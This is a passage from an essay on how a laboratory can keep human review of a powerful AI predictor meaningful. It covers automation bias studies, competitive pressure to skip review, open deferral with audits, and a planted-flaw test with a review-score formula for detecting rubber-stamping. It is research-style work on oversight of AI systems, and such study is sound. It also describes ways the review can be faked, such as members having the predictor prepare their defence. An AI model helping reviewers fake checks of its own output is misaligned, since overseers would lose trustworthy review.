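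Evidence from teaching supports the idea. In Sankaranarayanan's study, novice programmers were much more likely to be able to repair AI-written code alone if they had been required to explain it first. Buçinca and colleagues cite a classroom study in which students learned more from demanding, active lessons, although they preferred passive lessons and thought they learned more from those. Both studies concern learners, whose teachers know the right answers, whereas a research team would often have to judge a defence without knowing whether the conclusion was true.

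Asking people to consider a different case may not help much. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, while others had to say what would happen if a step changed. The what-if group accepted flawed work most often and the assumptions group least often, but neither differed significantly from people who got no questions. Participants still considered the what-if questions more helpful.

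The laboratory can make a member's defence of a design harder to fake by asking the predictor the same what-if questions afterwards and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, either the member or the predictor has missed something. This takes at least one extra meeting per design, and a fluent speaker may still persuade colleagues who know no more than the speaker does.

### When competitors skip the review

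All these rules slow the team down. Amdahl's law implies that as AI speeds up the other work, review takes up a larger share of the total time, so a competitor gains more by skipping it. A three-day review is 23% of the total time when a design takes ten days to build, but 75% when the design takes one day.

A laboratory under this pressure might keep the procedures but do them badly. Members could write 0.95 for every design before looking at the predictor's answer, or ask the predictor to prepare their defence. The resulting records would make a later reader even more likely to think that people had examined the design than if there were no procedures.

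Many countries require airports by law to use planted threats, so airports there can't gain an advantage by dropping them. A similar rule for AI laboratories would remove some of the pressure to drop such procedures. Without one, a laboratory could save time by reviewing every new kind of design but only one in five familiar designs, chosen at random. For the rest, it would openly record that it had deferred to the predictor.

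### The case for deferring openly

Someone could argue that the laboratory should defer on nearly everything and use the time it saves for audits. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, people working with an AI that was 90% accurate did worse than the AI alone, and were right only 81% of the time. The researchers also suggest sharing responsibility with hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once and may be better placed to notice a malfunction than a physician with a patient waiting.

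Openly deferring to the predictor is better than requiring a review that nobody can perform, because it leads to the same decisions with less work and without pretending that someone checked them. Auditors could compare the predictor's past answers with what happened, look for kinds of questions it answers badly, and check that the queries it was given described the right system.

The audits would be weakest for new designs, because auditors would have no outcomes to compare with the predictor's answers. They would have to decide which answers looked suspicious, which takes some of the understanding that the reviewers lacked. If nobody practises assessing designs, the laboratory may also run out of people who can audit the assessments. Whether the laboratory should keep its reviewers therefore depends on whether they can still find errors, which it can measure.

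### A test for rubber-stamping

The laboratory could give the team a set of past designs whose results it knows, after planting a serious flaw in half of them. Each comes with a predictor's answer of 0.98 and a plausible explanation. The laboratory mixes these cases into the team's normal work and calculates

review score = share of flawed designs rejected − share of sound designs rejected

A team's score is the share of flawed designs it rejects minus the share of sound designs it rejects. A team that rejects 16 of 20 flawed designs and 3 of 20 sound ones scores 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. A team that approves everything scores 0. A team that rejects one design in ten at random also scores 0 on average, even though its records would contain plenty of rejections.

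The team should also judge similar designs without the predictor. Comparing the two scores helps to show what has gone wrong:

| Score with the predictor | Score without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The team is still reviewing designs |
| Low | High | The team can find flaws but defers or has stopped looking |
| Low | Low | The team can't perform the review |
| High | Low | The explanations make flaws easy to see, or the team has learned to recognise planted ones |

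By the end of the experiment, the physicians who classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer would belong in the second row. Retraining them in cardiology would not have fixed their problem, because they could already hear the difference.

A small team needs a long time to get a reliable score. If it catches 16 of 20 planted flaws, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough data for a proper statistical analysis and using a large, representative set of threats. The laboratory would probably have to combine results from all its members over several months, so it could assess the team long before it could assess any one person.

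Someone also has to invent the flaws and know they are serious, so the test can measure whether people catch mistakes that a human expert would recognise, but not whether they would catch one that only a superhuman predictor could make. If the team's score with the predictor isn't clearly above zero even on recognisable mistakes, the laboratory should stop recording the team's approvals as reviews.
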